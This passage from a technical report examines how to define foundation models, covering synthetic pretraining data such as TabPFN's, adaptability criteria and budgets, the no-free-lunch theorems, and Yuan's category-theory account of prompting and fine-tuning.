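TabPFN, which predicts missing values in tables, is the strangest case because none of its pretraining data describe anything real. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) generated about 100 million artificial tables for *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*. For each table, their program drew a random graph of causes and effects, fed random noise into the graph's starting points, and transformed the numbers along every link with small neural networks, decision trees or other functions.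 It then picked some points in the graph as columns and another as the target column. The researchers hid part of the target column and trained the model to fill it in. After pretraining, TabPFN can do the same for a real table given as input.

This dataset has only one source, a computer program. It contains no facts about medicine or finance, so it is hard to say that it has data on any economically useful task. Yet on real tables with up to 10,000 rows, TabPFN did better in 2.8 seconds than the strongest competing methods did after four hours of tuning. The relevant measure of breadth here is how well the dataset covers the patterns in real tables. According to *Seldon TFM family* (2026), such a model works well on a table "to the extent that this table resembles those drawn from the prior", where the prior is the recipe for the artificial tables. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit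 Risk Prediction* (2026) adds that no single recipe is likely to cover the variety of real tables, which is why later versions use more varied recipes.

Self-supervision does little to settle whether TabPFN is a foundation model, and it is debatable whether predicting hidden targets in synthetic tables counts as self-supervision. Whether TabPFN was trained at scale depends on whether scale refers to data or compute. It was trained on an enormous number of tables, but pretraining took only two weeks on eight consumer graphics processors.

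### Condition or usual cause

In each of these cases, whether the data count as broad depends on which tasks one has in mind. Some researchers also judge the quality of data by its intended use. *A Roadmap for MEG Foundation Models* (2026), on models of the brain's magnetic signals, recommends a corpus that spans the populations, recording systems and conditions "relevant to its intended downstream applications". This is sensible advice for a developer, but as a definition of breadth it would make the Stanford definition's first condition, broad data, depend on its second, adaptability to a wide range of tasks. The first condition would then exclude few models that the second did not already exclude.

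If broad data is a separate condition, it makes a difference only for a model that adapts to many tasks despite narrow training data. A model that has broad data but adapts to nothing already fails the requirement of adaptability. TabPFN is the closest real example of a model with narrow data that adapts widely, at least if "broad" data must contain information about the world, and researchers still call it a foundation model. Hollmann and colleagues support the label by showing that TabPFN can be fine-tuned, generate new data and produce reusable representations. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* goes further and looks for the defining breadth in the representations a model develops, so the test applies to the model rather than its data.

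There is good evidence that varied data help. Aurora's forecasts improved as Bodnar and colleagues added more datasets to its pretraining, and *Real-TabPFN* (2025) reports better results on 29 small datasets after further pretraining on real tables. But very different data can lead to similar abilities. According to *TabICLv2* (2026), a model pretrained on real tables can compete with those pretrained on artificial ones. The effect of the data is also difficult to isolate. *Shaping the Prior* (2026) notes that the second version of TabPFN changed both the artificial tables and the architecture, so nobody can credit the gains to the tables alone.

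A higher breadth score does not always mean a more useful model. Wettig and colleagues reweighted the topics in their web corpus to suit two of nine test tasks, which raised the share of science and technology from 4% to about 26%. Topic entropy, which is higher when data are spread more evenly, fell from 4.4 bits to about 3.9, yet average accuracy on the nine tasks rose from 51.6% to 53.7%. The models were small and the tests were similar, so the result is weak evidence about adaptability in general.

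Breadth of data is therefore probably better understood as the usual cause of adaptability than as a separate condition. It is still a useful early sign, because a regulator can ask about data before training begins. Without it, the definition would still cover BERT, GPT-3 and CLIP and would avoid the awkward question about TabPFN, but every borderline case would then depend on the phrase "a wide range of downstream tasks" alone.

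## Adaptability to many tasks as a criterion

The Stanford wording doesn't specify which tasks count, how people may adapt the model, or how well it must then perform. Two people can therefore agree on every test result for a model and still disagree about whether it is a foundation model.

### The missing details

The tasks under consideration form a task space, $T$. The Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark (VTAB), a set of tests for image models, is a good precedent for choosing one. *A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark* (Zhai, Puigcerver and colleagues, 2019) defines its task space as the tasks that "a human can solve, from visual input alone". VTAB represents this space with 19 tasks, including recognising flowers, detecting cancer in tissue images and estimating the distance to the nearest vehicle. Sorting objects by the spelling of their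 names falls outside the space because it takes more than sight.

A task also includes how people score the answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats scoring rules and judges as part of a language-model benchmark, so the same essay questions with a harsher judge are a different task. A task space may contain only one task. McDermott and colleagues call this case technically valid but uninteresting, and conclude that any claim about a foundation model has to specify the task space.

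Each task $t$ then needs a weight $w_t$, and the weights add up to 1. They can be equal, or they could reflect how often people need each task.

The next two terms are the permitted methods of adaptation, $A$, and the adaptation budget, $b$, which limits the data, computation and labour for each task. Bommasani and colleagues argue that the budget should include any data used to choose the method, as well as the data used to apply it. They also cite a finding that a well-tuned prompt can be worth about 100 training examples. Someone who tries fifty prompts on a labelled test and keeps the best one has used labelled data, even though the model's parameters never changed.

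Finally, each task needs its own quality bar, $q_t$, because 60% accuracy is poor on yes-or-no questions and good when there are a thousand possible answers. And someone must set the share of tasks, $s$, on which the model has to clear the bar. A pretrained model $M$ is then adaptable if

$$\sum_{t \in T} w_t \cdot \mathbf{1}\left[\max_{a \in A_b(t)} Q_t(a(M)) \geq q_t\right] \geq s$$

Here $A_b(t)$ is the set of permitted methods that stay within budget $b$ on task $t$, $a(M)$ is the model after adaptation by method $a$, and $Q_t$ is its score on the task. The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\ldots]$ equals 1 if the bracketed condition is true and 0 otherwise. The formula takes the best result that any permitted method can achieve on each task within the budget, adds up the weights of the tasks where that result passes the threshold, and compares the total with the required share. It is this report's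 own illustration of the choices involved, and no standards body or research field has adopted it.

VTAB uses a simpler score, the expected performance over a distribution of tasks when each task supplies $n$ labelled examples. Excellent results on some tasks can raise this average enough to make up for failure on others, which is not possible when counting the tasks on which a model reaches a threshold. Zhai and colleagues also score a pretrained network together with a training method, whereas the Stanford definition attributes adaptability to the model alone. One way to score the model alone is to take its highest score across training methods.

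Without a limit on the budget, meeting the condition would depend almost not at all on pretraining, since anyone with enough data could discard the pretrained parameters and train from scratch. Zhai and colleagues compared the two approaches after extensive tuning. With 1,000 labelled images per task, a network trained from scratch averaged 59.2% accuracy and one pretrained on ImageNet averaged 71.2%. With all the available labels, the averages were 86.4% and 91.1%, so the advantage of pretraining fell from 12 percentage points to 4.7.

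### An example with 100 tasks

In an invented example, the task space has 100 equally weighted tasks. With prompting alone, model A meets the required standard on 80 of them and model B on 40. With 1,000 labelled examples per task, A meets it on 82 and B on 95. Which model counts as more adaptable therefore depends on the method of adaptation.

| Required share | Prompting alone | 1,000 labelled examples per task |
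|---|---|---|
| 75% | Only A qualifies | Both qualify |
| 90% | Neither qualifies | Only B qualifies |

The table contains all four possible verdicts, although the models are the same throughout. A company with no labelled data and a hospital with a large archive could reasonably disagree about which of the two models is a foundation model.

The weights can also reverse a verdict. Suppose B, even with the labelled examples, fails on five tasks that A can do, and these five account for half of what users need. If they get half the total weight and the other 95 tasks share the rest equally, B's share drops from 95% to 50%. A can do the five and 77 of the others, so its share is 50% + (77/95 × 50%), or about 90.5%. At a required share of 90%, A now qualifies and B does not.

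Even with equal weights, the result depends on how someone divides up the tasks, much as the entropy of a corpus depends on its categories. Translation might be one of the 18 tasks that A fails with labelled examples. Splitting it into 20 language pairs that A also fails would lower A's share from 82% to 82/119, or 69%, below the required 75%.

The rankings of real models also change with the amount of adaptation allowed. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) tested 61 language models on 24 benchmarks, first as released and then after fine-tuning every model on the same data for each benchmark. Fine-tuning raised the average agreement between the benchmarks' rankings from 0.52 to 0.76, measured by Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks put a given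 pair of models in the same order about 76% of the time before fine-tuning and 88% afterwards.

One likely reason is that some models' training had included more material resembling the tests. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argue that this may make one model family seem better than another. It could explain Model A's lead in the prompting column. The result also suggests that the choice of tasks matters less for rankings once every model has had the same preparation. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to measure adaptability, but most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice tests, and a ranking doesn't establish how adaptable a model must be to count as a foundation model.

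Measured adaptability also depends on which adaptation methods are permitted. Zhai and colleagues adapted the same pretrained image networks in two ways, by fine-tuning all the parameters and by training only a simple classifier on top of a frozen network. One model beat two self-supervised rivals when the networks were frozen but lost to both by a wide margin with full fine-tuning. Giving models an equal budget is not always fair either. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) applied a budget that suited a Llama model to a Gemma model, which looked weak on one objective but improved with a larger one.

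The evidence is mixed on how much the weighting matters in practice. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) compared 55 strong language models on every possible set of four tasks from the eight in the SuperGLUE benchmark. Across the 70 sets, six different models came first. But Zhai and colleagues tried seven alternative ways of combining VTAB scores and got similar rankings each time. Their image models probably differed far more in quality than the 55 language models did, so the weighting may mainly affect close cases, which any definition with a cut-off will have.

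Chance can also decide whether a borderline model meets the criterion. According to *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), VTAB's test sets range from 711 to 73,728 images. For a model with a true accuracy of 80%, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points on the smallest set and about 0.3 on the largest.

### Why the range cannot be all tasks

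A definition cannot avoid choosing tasks by requiring adaptability to all of them. The no-free-lunch theorems show why. They concern learning algorithms, which take examples and return predictions for new inputs.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate the idea with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds, and each kind is either tasty or not. Suppose a learner has tasted six kinds, which leaves four possible ways to label the other two. Any prediction is right about both kinds in one case, one kind in two cases, and neither in one case, so every learner is right half the time on average. In the 1990s, David Wolpert proved general versions of this result, which show that no algorithm predicts unseen cases better than random guessing when averaged over all possible tasks.

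A pretrained model combined with a fine-tuning method is also a learning algorithm in this sense, because it takes labelled examples and returns a classifier. Suppose that $T$ contains every possible way of labelling a set of inputs "yes" or "no", that all these tasks have equal weight, and that success means at least 75% accuracy on 100 unseen inputs. Any model then succeeds on about one task in 3.5 million, the same as the chance of getting at least 75 heads in 100 coin tosses. This is true of both GPT-3 and a network with random parameters, so the condition could not distinguish them, whatever share of tasks it required.

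Critics have concentrated on the theorem's assumption that all labellings are equally likely. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) points out that under this assumption, a thousand years of blue skies would leave a green sky tomorrow just as likely as a blue one. No algorithm can learn in such a world, because past examples carry no information about new ones. Wolpert answers that nobody can rule out such a world in advance, and that anyone who thinks their algorithm is better must justify a different assumption. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert has not justified the uniform assumption either. This seems right, and it removes most of the theorem's sceptical force.

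A weaker result still holds without any assumption about likelihood. For any algorithm that learns from data alone, there is a task on which it does badly and another algorithm does well. So if $T$ contains all tasks and $s$ is 100%, no model qualifies, however good its pretraining.

A prompt can state a rule instead of giving examples, but for nearly all tasks a complete statement of the rule would be about as long as the list of answers. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, measure the complexity of data by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Of all the ways to label 100 inputs "yes" or "no", at most one in 512 can be produced by a program at least ten bits shorter than the plain list of answers.

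The no free lunch theorems concern performance averaged over all possible tasks, most of which are very different from the tasks people care about. Goldblum and colleagues show that real datasets are highly compressible and that neural networks favour simple patterns, even in data they weren't designed for. In one experiment, they rearranged tables of data, such as records of airline delays, into images and trained image-recognition networks on them. The networks learned enough to guarantee better-than-chance predictions on new rows, although the images had no meaningful spatial structure. This helps explain how one model can serve many real tasks without contradicting the theorems.

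Someone could try to build the range from this idea by giving simpler tasks more weight, so that the weights follow from a principle instead of a committee's preferences. But no program can compute this kind of complexity in general, and a very simple task can be of little use, such as deciding whether a sentence has an even number of letters.

### What "can" depends on

The maximum in the formula is taken over known methods, and researchers keep inventing new ones. An unchanged model may therefore fail the condition one year and pass it the next. It cannot go from passing to failing while the tasks, weights, bars and budget stay the same, because the old methods are still available.

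"Can" might instead mean that a suitable method exists, whether or not anyone has found it. This reading is far too broad, because one could always overwrite a bad network's parameters with those of a good network of the same design, which takes no training data and hardly any computation. Any sensible list of allowed methods would exclude this one, but the definition would then need such a list.

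Whether a model seems adaptable can depend on which techniques assessors know, as prompting shows. Bommasani and colleagues mention that adding "TL;DR" to an article improved a language model's summaries without changing its parameters. They also doubt that standard task-based tests would have revealed GPT-3's ability to learn from examples in a prompt, and think people had to interact with the model to find it. An assessor who knew only about fine-tuning would have missed much of what people could do with GPT-3, even after applying the methods of the time correctly.

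Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed many such techniques, including better prompts, access to tools and choosing the best of several answers. They expressed each improvement as the increase in training compute that would have had the same effect, which was more than fivefold for most techniques and more than twentyfold for some. Tools also complicate the definition, because if a language model reaches the required level in arithmetic by calling a calculator, it isn't obvious that the result should be attributed to the model. The definition would therefore have to specify whether the permitted methods include tools.

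Parameter-efficient fine-tuning widens the range of cases in which a model "can" be adapted, because it needs less memory and storage. A popular version, LoRA, leaves each of the model's weight matrices $W$ fixed and learns a small correction $BA$, the product of two narrow matrices, so the adapted model uses $W + BA$. If $W$ is 4,096 × 4,096, it has about 16.8 million entries. If $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows, they have 65,536 entries between them, 256 times fewer. An organisation without enough memory to fine-tune a large model in full, or enough storage for a complete copy per task, may still be able to adapt it this way.

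In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) learned a single vector for each layer of a model and added it unchanged for every input. Across 17 tasks and 18 language models, average accuracy rose from 62.0% to 74.6%, while LoRA reached 74.5%. On one model with 1.5 billion parameters, their method trained about 40,000 parameters and LoRA trained 9.2 million.

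Borrowing Aristotle's distinction between a capacity and its exercise, Gröger and colleagues conclude that the model already has the expertise and that adaptation mostly activates it. If they are right, a model that "becomes" adaptable when someone invents a technique was adaptable all along, which supports reading "can" as a fixed property of the parameters. The evidence is strong for ordinary tasks but weaker for arbitrary ones. Keeping only the part of LoRA's change that was the same for every input preserved 85% of the gain on the 17 tasks, but 74% on a made-up cipher and lookup table that no model could have known beforehand. Finding the right vector also took training examples, so a user without any could not have activated the expertise this way.

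Adaptability also depends on who is doing the adapting. Bommasani and colleagues note that full fine-tuning requires access to the model's internal gradients, while a customer who can only send text and read the reply has to rely on prompting. In the example with 100 tasks, a company that sold model B only through such a service would have a model that clears 95 tasks for its own engineers and 40 for its customers. (The European Union's AI Act refers to competence instead of adaptability.)

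### Transfer learning, multi-task learning and zero-shot ability

Transfer learning means using what a model learned on one task to do better on another. The review *Foundation models for high-energy physics* argues that the Stanford definition essentially describes transfer learning, which was not new, and that the novelty was in the scale. This is largely true of the mechanism, but the definition also requires a wide range of tasks, whereas one successful transfer is enough to demonstrate transfer learning. The review's own criteria do not specify how many tasks a model must handle or how varied they must be, so they include L-GATr, a model pretrained to classify particle jets and then fine-tuned to classify jets in other datasets. L-GATr's developers do not claim that it is a foundation model.

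Measures of transfer also compare a model with an unpretrained version of itself, whereas the formula above compares it with a fixed threshold, so the two can disagree. In VTAB, with 1,000 labelled images and extensive tuning, ImageNet pretraining raised accuracy on a test with 100 categories of object from 20.4% to 48.9%, a large gain, but the network was still wrong more than half the time. On a test of locating simple shapes, the pretrained network scored 89.0%, which might meet a reasonable threshold, but a network trained from scratch scored almost as high, at 88.2%.

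In multi-task learning, developers train one model on several tasks together, so they must know the tasks in advance. Adaptability concerns tasks that come later. The Visual Decathlon, an image benchmark for multi-task learning, lets developers train on all ten of its tasks jointly but forbids outside data. VTAB, an image benchmark for adaptability, allows almost any outside data but forbids pretraining on its tasks. A multi-task model can still be adaptable if people can fine-tune it for new tasks.

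Meta-learning is closer to the adaptability criterion, because it trains a model to be good at learning new tasks through practice at learning them. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes foundation models as a mixed case, because people adapt them to new tasks as they would a meta-learned model, but their pretraining does not follow the meta-learning procedure. This description fits BERT, whose pretraining included no practice at fine-tuning, but it fits TabPFN poorly, because each artificial table in its pretraining was a small new task to learn from examples.

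In the formula, zero-shot ability is the case where the budget for examples is zero and a written instruction is the only permitted method. A model such as BERT can be adaptable without having demonstrated zero-shot ability. A model that does 80 tasks from instructions may, like model A, improve very little with further training, but it is still adaptable in the Stanford sense, which covers prompting.

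## A category-theory account of what pretraining makes possible

Tests can show that a pretrained model adapts to many tasks, but not why training on one task, such as guessing hidden words, prepares it for others. The Stanford report has a chapter on that question, and *On the Power of Foundation Models* (Yuan, 2023) answers a version of it with category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes objects by their relationships to one another. Neither account distinguishes foundation models from other models.

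### Pretraining and adaptation in the Stanford report

In their theory chapter, Bommasani and colleagues divide the process into two phases. Pretraining uses a distribution of raw data, $p_{\text{pre}}$, and a loss $\ell_{\text{pre}}(x;\theta)$, which measures how badly a model with parameters $\theta$ does on an example $x$. The average loss over the distribution is

$$L_{\text{pre}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{pre}}}[\ell_{\text{pre}}(x;\theta)]$$

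Developers cannot compute this average exactly, so they minimise the average over the examples they have. The result is a set of parameters, $\hat{\theta}_{\text{FM}}$.

In the adaptation phase, someone chooses further parameters $\gamma$ from a set $\Gamma$ to lower the average loss on one task, $L_{\text{adapt}}$. There may be a limit on how complex these parameters can be, $C(\gamma;\hat{\theta}_{\text{FM}}) \leq c_0$, which works much like part of an adaptation budget. The lowest loss that anyone could reach within the limit is

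$$L^{\star}_{\text{adapt}}(\hat{\theta}_{\text{FM}}) = \min_{\gamma \in \Gamma,\; C(\gamma;\hat{\theta}_{\text{FM}}) \leq c_0} L_{\text{adapt}}(\gamma, \hat{\theta}_{\text{FM}})$$

If BERT is frozen and only the new layer is trained on the film reviews, $\hat{\theta}_{\text{FM}}$ stands for BERT's pretrained parameters, $\gamma$ for the new layer's weights, and $L^{\star}_{\text{adapt}}$ for the loss that would remain even with unlimited labelled sentences. With a limited number of sentences, the loss will be somewhat higher. Ordinary learning theory already deals with this difference, called generalization error. Bommasani and colleagues leave open the new problem of when and why a small $L_{\text{pre}}$ implies a small $L^{\star}_{\text{adapt}}$.

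Njaradi and Dominé (2026), in *Optimal Representation Size*, study a simplified model that replaces pretraining with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which data vary most, and adaptation with linear regression. They calculate exactly how much unlabelled data it takes to replace one labelled example in this model. They also find that the most compressed representations work best when unlabelled data are abundant and labelled data scarce, while larger ones work better when pretraining data are limited. *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale* (2026) identifies a property, "caulkability", that is sufficient for larger pretrained models to need fewer labelled examples, but offers no algorithm for training a model to have it.

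In real models, a lower pretraining loss does not reliably predict better downstream performance. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares language models that differ only in weight decay, a pretraining setting that keeps parameters small. In three of the five groups of models, some with a lower pretraining loss did worse on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) cites earlier studies in which better pretraining loss did not improve downstream performance, or even harmed it. These results reflect both $L^{\star}_{\text{adapt}}$ and generalization error, so they do not settle the theoretical question, but they make a simple answer unlikely.

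The chapter's formulas describe a procedure that nearly any model can go through. Someone could pretrain a spam filter on two thousand emails and adjust it for one office, and every symbol above would have a meaning, so the filter would count as a foundation model if the formulas were the definition. They cover one downstream task at a time and set no maximum for $L^{\star}_{\text{adapt}}$. Breadth comes in only through a footnote, where Bommasani and colleagues write that people will adapt foundation models to "many or all natural tasks", whereas work on transfer learning usually considers a fixed number. The formulas also leave out in-context learning, as the chapter acknowledges, because a person who adapts GPT-3 by putting examples in its prompt, as most people did, does not minimise any loss.

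### Categories and functors

Yuan, a researcher at Tsinghua University, sets the statistical problems aside by assuming unlimited data and computing power and a model that makes no errors on its pretraining task, which Yuan calls the pretext task. Yuan then asks whether people could use such a model for everything. Yuan first posted the paper in 2022, published it in 2023 and has revised it since. The theorem numbers below follow the revised version, in which Theorems 3, 5 and 6 correspond to Theorems 1, 2 and 3 of the 2023 text.

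A category consists of objects and arrows between them. When one arrow ends where another begins, the two combine into a single arrow, and every object has an arrow to itself that changes nothing. For example, the objects could be four texts: "the", "the cat", "the cat sat" and "the dog". There is an arrow from one text to another whenever adding words to the end of the first, or adding nothing, gives the second. The arrows from "the" to "the cat" and from "the cat" to "the cat sat" combine into an arrow from "the" to "the cat sat". There is no arrow between "the cat" and "the dog".

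A functor is a map from one category to another that preserves the way arrows combine. The functors that matter here go to the category of sets, so such a functor $T$ assigns a set $T(X)$ to every object $X$, and a function from $T(X)$ to $T(Y)$ to every arrow from $X$ to $Y$. Each object $X$ has its own functor, which assigns to every object $Y$ the set of arrows from $X$ to $Y$. A functor is representable if it is the same, up to relabelling, as the functor of some object, which is called its representative.

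The table gives the size of each set in the example. The first four rows are the functors of the four texts, and the last two are tasks.

| | "the" | "the cat" | "the cat sat" | "the dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrows from "the" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Arrows from "the cat" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Arrows from "the cat sat" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Arrows from "the dog" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Task: mentions a cat | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
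| Task: mentions an animal | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The task "mentions a cat" is representable because its row is identical to the row for "the cat", but no text has the same row as "mentions an animal", so that task is not representable.

### From a trained model to a category

Write $f(X)$ for the model's internal representation of an input $X$, usually a vector, and $\text{Hom}(X,Y)$ for the set of arrows from $X$ to $Y$. In the 2023 version, the pretext task determines the arrows. Yuan calls a foundation model "ideal" if some rule $k$, chosen without looking at the data, recovers all of them from the representations:

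$$k(f(X), f(Y)) = \text{Hom}(X,Y)$$

The revised version instead builds the category from the trained model. Inputs with the same representation count as one object, since no calculation that starts from the representation can tell them apart. The arrows depend on the type of training. Contrastive learning, which was used to train CLIP, moves the vectors of matching items together and those of other items apart. In this case, the one arrow from $X$ to $Y$ is the difference $f(Y) - f(X)$. For a language model, there is one arrow from $X$ to $Y$ if adding tokens to $X$ produces $Y$, as in the example with four texts. The arrow's label gives the probabilities of everything the model might write after $Y$.

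Yuan had used the same direction in *A Categorical Framework of General Intelligence* (2023), and conceded there that it looks circular. The definition obtains an object's relationships from its representation, which is supposed to encode them. In practice it is not circular, because a neural network computes the vectors first and the rule $k$ then produces the relationships from them.

A task is a functor $T$ on this category, where $T(X)$ is the correct output for $X$. The model solves the task if its output is isomorphic to $T(X)$ for every input $X$, so a classifier with 99% accuracy does not count as solving it. Requiring $T$ to be a functor also rules out some ordinary questions, at least in their simplest form. For example, "Has exactly two words" would give a one-member set for "the cat" and an empty set for "the cat sat". The category has an arrow from the first text to the second,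 so a functor would need a function from the one-member set to the empty set, and no such function exists.

### What prompting can solve

By Theorem 3, prompting can solve a task if and only if the task is representable, and the best prompt is then its representative. The proof uses the Yoneda lemma, by which an object's relationships to all other objects contain all the information about it. It follows that $k$ would return the right answer for every input if a user could supply the task $T$ itself. But the user can supply only a prompt $P$, which the model converts into the functor of $P$. The output for $X$ is the set of arrows from $P$ to $X$, which is right for every $X$ exactly when $T$ and the functor of $P$ are the same. In the table, "the cat" is the right prompt for the first task, and no prompt solves the second.

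Yuan applies the theorem to a 2018 method that trains a network to recognise whether an image has been turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. This pretext task relates each picture only to its own rotated copies and does not link one picture of a dog to another, so "contains a dog" is not representable. In 2023, Yuan concluded that prompting "cannot solve complicated downstream tasks like segmentation or classification" after such training. Yuan admitted that models trained this way do work for those tasks, but explained that partial accuracy does not count as success. A network may retain information about content that the task never required, so the revised corollary is only that the rotation task by itself does not guarantee success. This weaker claim is easier to believe, but it no longer limits what any actual model can do.

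The theorem concerns prompts made of real inputs, such as words. Someone who adjusts the prompt's vectors directly can go beyond representable tasks, in effect by supplying a row that no text has. How far beyond depends on the network. Wang and Chauhan (2023), in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, prove that there is a transformer strong enough to approximate any sequence-to-sequence function whose output changes at a limited rate, given a suitable prompt of this kind. But for a given single-layer transformer, they construct datasets that no prompt of any length can make it memorise. Yuan's framework does not account for the number of layers, which makes a large difference in these results.

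Language models need a separate theorem because they receive the prompt and the input as one text. The revised paper therefore defines a new task, $T_P$, whose answer is $T(X)$ for the text "$P$ followed by $X$" and which is empty for texts that do not begin with $P$. By Theorem 4, prompting solves the task if and only if the functor of some prompt $P$ is isomorphic to $T_P$. In the paper's example, the task is to count the words in $X$ and the prompt is "repeat the following sentence:". For the sentence "hello", the correct answer under $T_P$ is "1", but a model that follows the prompt writes "hello", so this prompt does not solve the task.

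Taken strictly, the condition allows this prompt, because two sets are isomorphic whenever they have the same number of members. If every input has one right answer, $T_P$ gives a one-member set for each text that begins with $P$, and so does the functor of $P$. The two are isomorphic, so the instruction to repeat a sentence would count as a solution to counting its words. The obvious fix is to compare the labels on the arrows too and require that the model's probabilities after "$P$ followed by $X$" be the right ones for every $X$, but then the theorem only restates what it means for a prompt to work.

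### What fine-tuning can solve

By Theorem 5, fine-tuning an ideal model can solve any task on its category, not only representable ones, given enough resources. Yuan uses "fine-tuning" to mean training a second network, attached to the frozen model, to turn representations into answers. A standard result, the Yoneda extension, guarantees that some function from representations to answers reproduces $T$. In the example, all four texts have different rows, so the second network can learn "mentions an animal" as a list of the rows that should get an answer. With the rotation model, fine-tuning can also produce the same output for every picture, which Yuan notes is impossible with a prompt.

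The theorem assumes "enough resources" and sets no limit on labelled examples, so the second network could memorise the answer for every input. Pretraining then contributes very little, because it only has to keep different inputs distinct, which the raw pixels of an image already do. The adaptability condition has the same weakness when it sets no limit on resources. Yuan calls the theorem a "raw upper bound" and points out that people usually fine-tune with a small network. Gröger and colleagues' experiments on real models are better evidence that pretraining already supplies much of what a new task needs.

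### Unseen objects

Theorem 6 concerns two categories, such as texts and images. It assumes that every text $X$ has a corresponding image $F(X)$, and that the arrows between two such images match the arrows between their texts. It also assumes a map $\hat{F}$ that turns the ideal representation of each text into the ideal representation of its image. Under these assumptions, $\hat{F}$ preserves the relationships between texts, and each of its outputs represents an image in the second category.

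Yuan uses this to explain why models can handle an "avocado chair" that appears in no training picture. The text has known relationships to "avocado" and "chair", and $\hat{F}$ carries these over to the images. In the 2023 version, Yuan also concluded that CLIP "is able to create new images", assuming that its network is invertible. In the revised version, Yuan claims only that CLIP can represent such images, and adds that producing one requires a separate generator. The correction is sensible because CLIP matches pictures with captions and does not generate images.

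The result is weaker than the name "generalization theorem" suggests. It assumes that $\hat{F}$ is correct for every text in the category, including "avocado chair". A model learns such a map from a limited number of pairs, and the theorem leaves open the hard question of why the map should also be correct for texts outside those pairs.

A further result extends the theorem to chains of categories, which helps when direct examples are scarce. For example, researchers have trained a map from other languages to English on pairs of translated texts, then used CLIP to get from English to images. This gave them a multilingual image model without a large collection of captions in every language.

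### The idealisations and the test as a definition

The framework assumes unlimited data and computing power, a perfect training algorithm and zero error on the pretext task. Yuan describes the unlimited resources as rhetorical, since the theorems require only the perfect result, which may be feasible on a small dataset of, say, 100,000 sentences. The framework also assumes no noise, so every object and relationship is definite, whereas a blurred photograph may leave it unclear whether a dog is an Alaskan or a Siberian husky. These simplifications are reasonable for studying what remains impossible under ideal conditions, but much less suitable for deciding whether an actual model belongs to a class.

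The closest thing to a definition in either version is the "ideal foundation model" of 2023, but it covers nearly the opposite of what most people want the term to cover. BERT, GPT-3 and CLIP are not ideal because they all make errors on their pretraining tasks. A table that stored every relationship would qualify, as Yuan accepts, and so would a perfect detector of rotated images.

The revised version has no such threshold. For both types of training it covers, every choice of parameters gives a category, and the paper states that even random weights produce a "possibly strange category". By the paper's own definitions, though, that category can be isomorphic to a trained network's, and the framework treats isomorphic categories as equal. In the contrastive case, there is exactly one arrow from any object to any other, so a trained network and a random one have isomorphic categories if both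 give every input its own vector. The same is true of GPT-3 and an untrained copy if each text has its own representation, because adding tokens leads from one text to the same later texts in both. Training changes only the labels, which isomorphism ignores.

Enriched categories might avoid this problem. They can replace each set of arrows with a quantity, such as a probability, so changing the quantity changes the category. Yuan names an enriched theory of language by Bradley, Terilla and Vlassopoulos as perhaps the most closely related earlier work. An enriched category would describe one model's relationships in more detail, but would not specify how broad the model's data or range of tasks must be. Yuan does not claim to supply those conditions, and asks only what follows if a model has mastered its pretext task.

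### Uses of the theorems

The framework's most useful point hardly depends on category theory. If a model gives two inputs the same representation, no prompt or added network that works from that representation can give them different answers. More data and computing power will not help if nothing in the pretext task leads the model to distinguish them. Before pretraining a model, developers can therefore compare the distinctions the pretext task requires with those the downstream tasks need. A mismatch is only a warning, because a network may learn distinctions that its pretext task did not require. Yuan hopes the framework will help developers choose pretext tasks, which they now do largely by trial and error.

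Theorems 3 and 5 together show that the method of adaptation can change a model's limits even under ideal conditions. This is another reason to state the method in any claim about adaptability.

A later paper in this style, *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* (2025), combines a categorical treatment of probability with information geometry, which measures distances between probability distributions, to connect a language model's training objective with the shape of its representations. McDermott and colleagues, who do not cite Yuan, leave pretraining out of their definition and start from what a user can ask a finished model to predict.

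## A definition based on performing any task without further training

McDermott and colleagues define a foundation model by what it can do after training. A user supplies an input and a task, and the model returns a prediction without fine-tuning. The researchers call this ability any-task inference. To define it mathematically, they treat the task as a second input alongside the data and assume that tasks, like data, follow a probability distribution. They credit that assumption to a 2000 paper by Jonathan Baxter.

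### Baxter's distribution of tasks

Learning theory usually represents a task as a probability distribution over inputs and their correct answers, such as photographs and the answers "Mary" and "not Mary". *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2000) added a second distribution, $Q$, over the tasks themselves, and called the result an environment of related tasks. In an environment for character recognition, $Q$ assigns most of its probability to tasks such as telling "A" from every other character.

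Baxter wanted to know when practice on some of these tasks helps with new ones. A learner chooses from a set of candidate rules, $\mathcal{H}$, such as all the classifiers that one can build on a particular set of image features. Baxter measures how well the set suits the environment by

$$\text{er}_Q(\mathcal{H}) = \mathbb{E}_{P \sim Q}\left[\inf_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \text{er}_P(h)\right]$$

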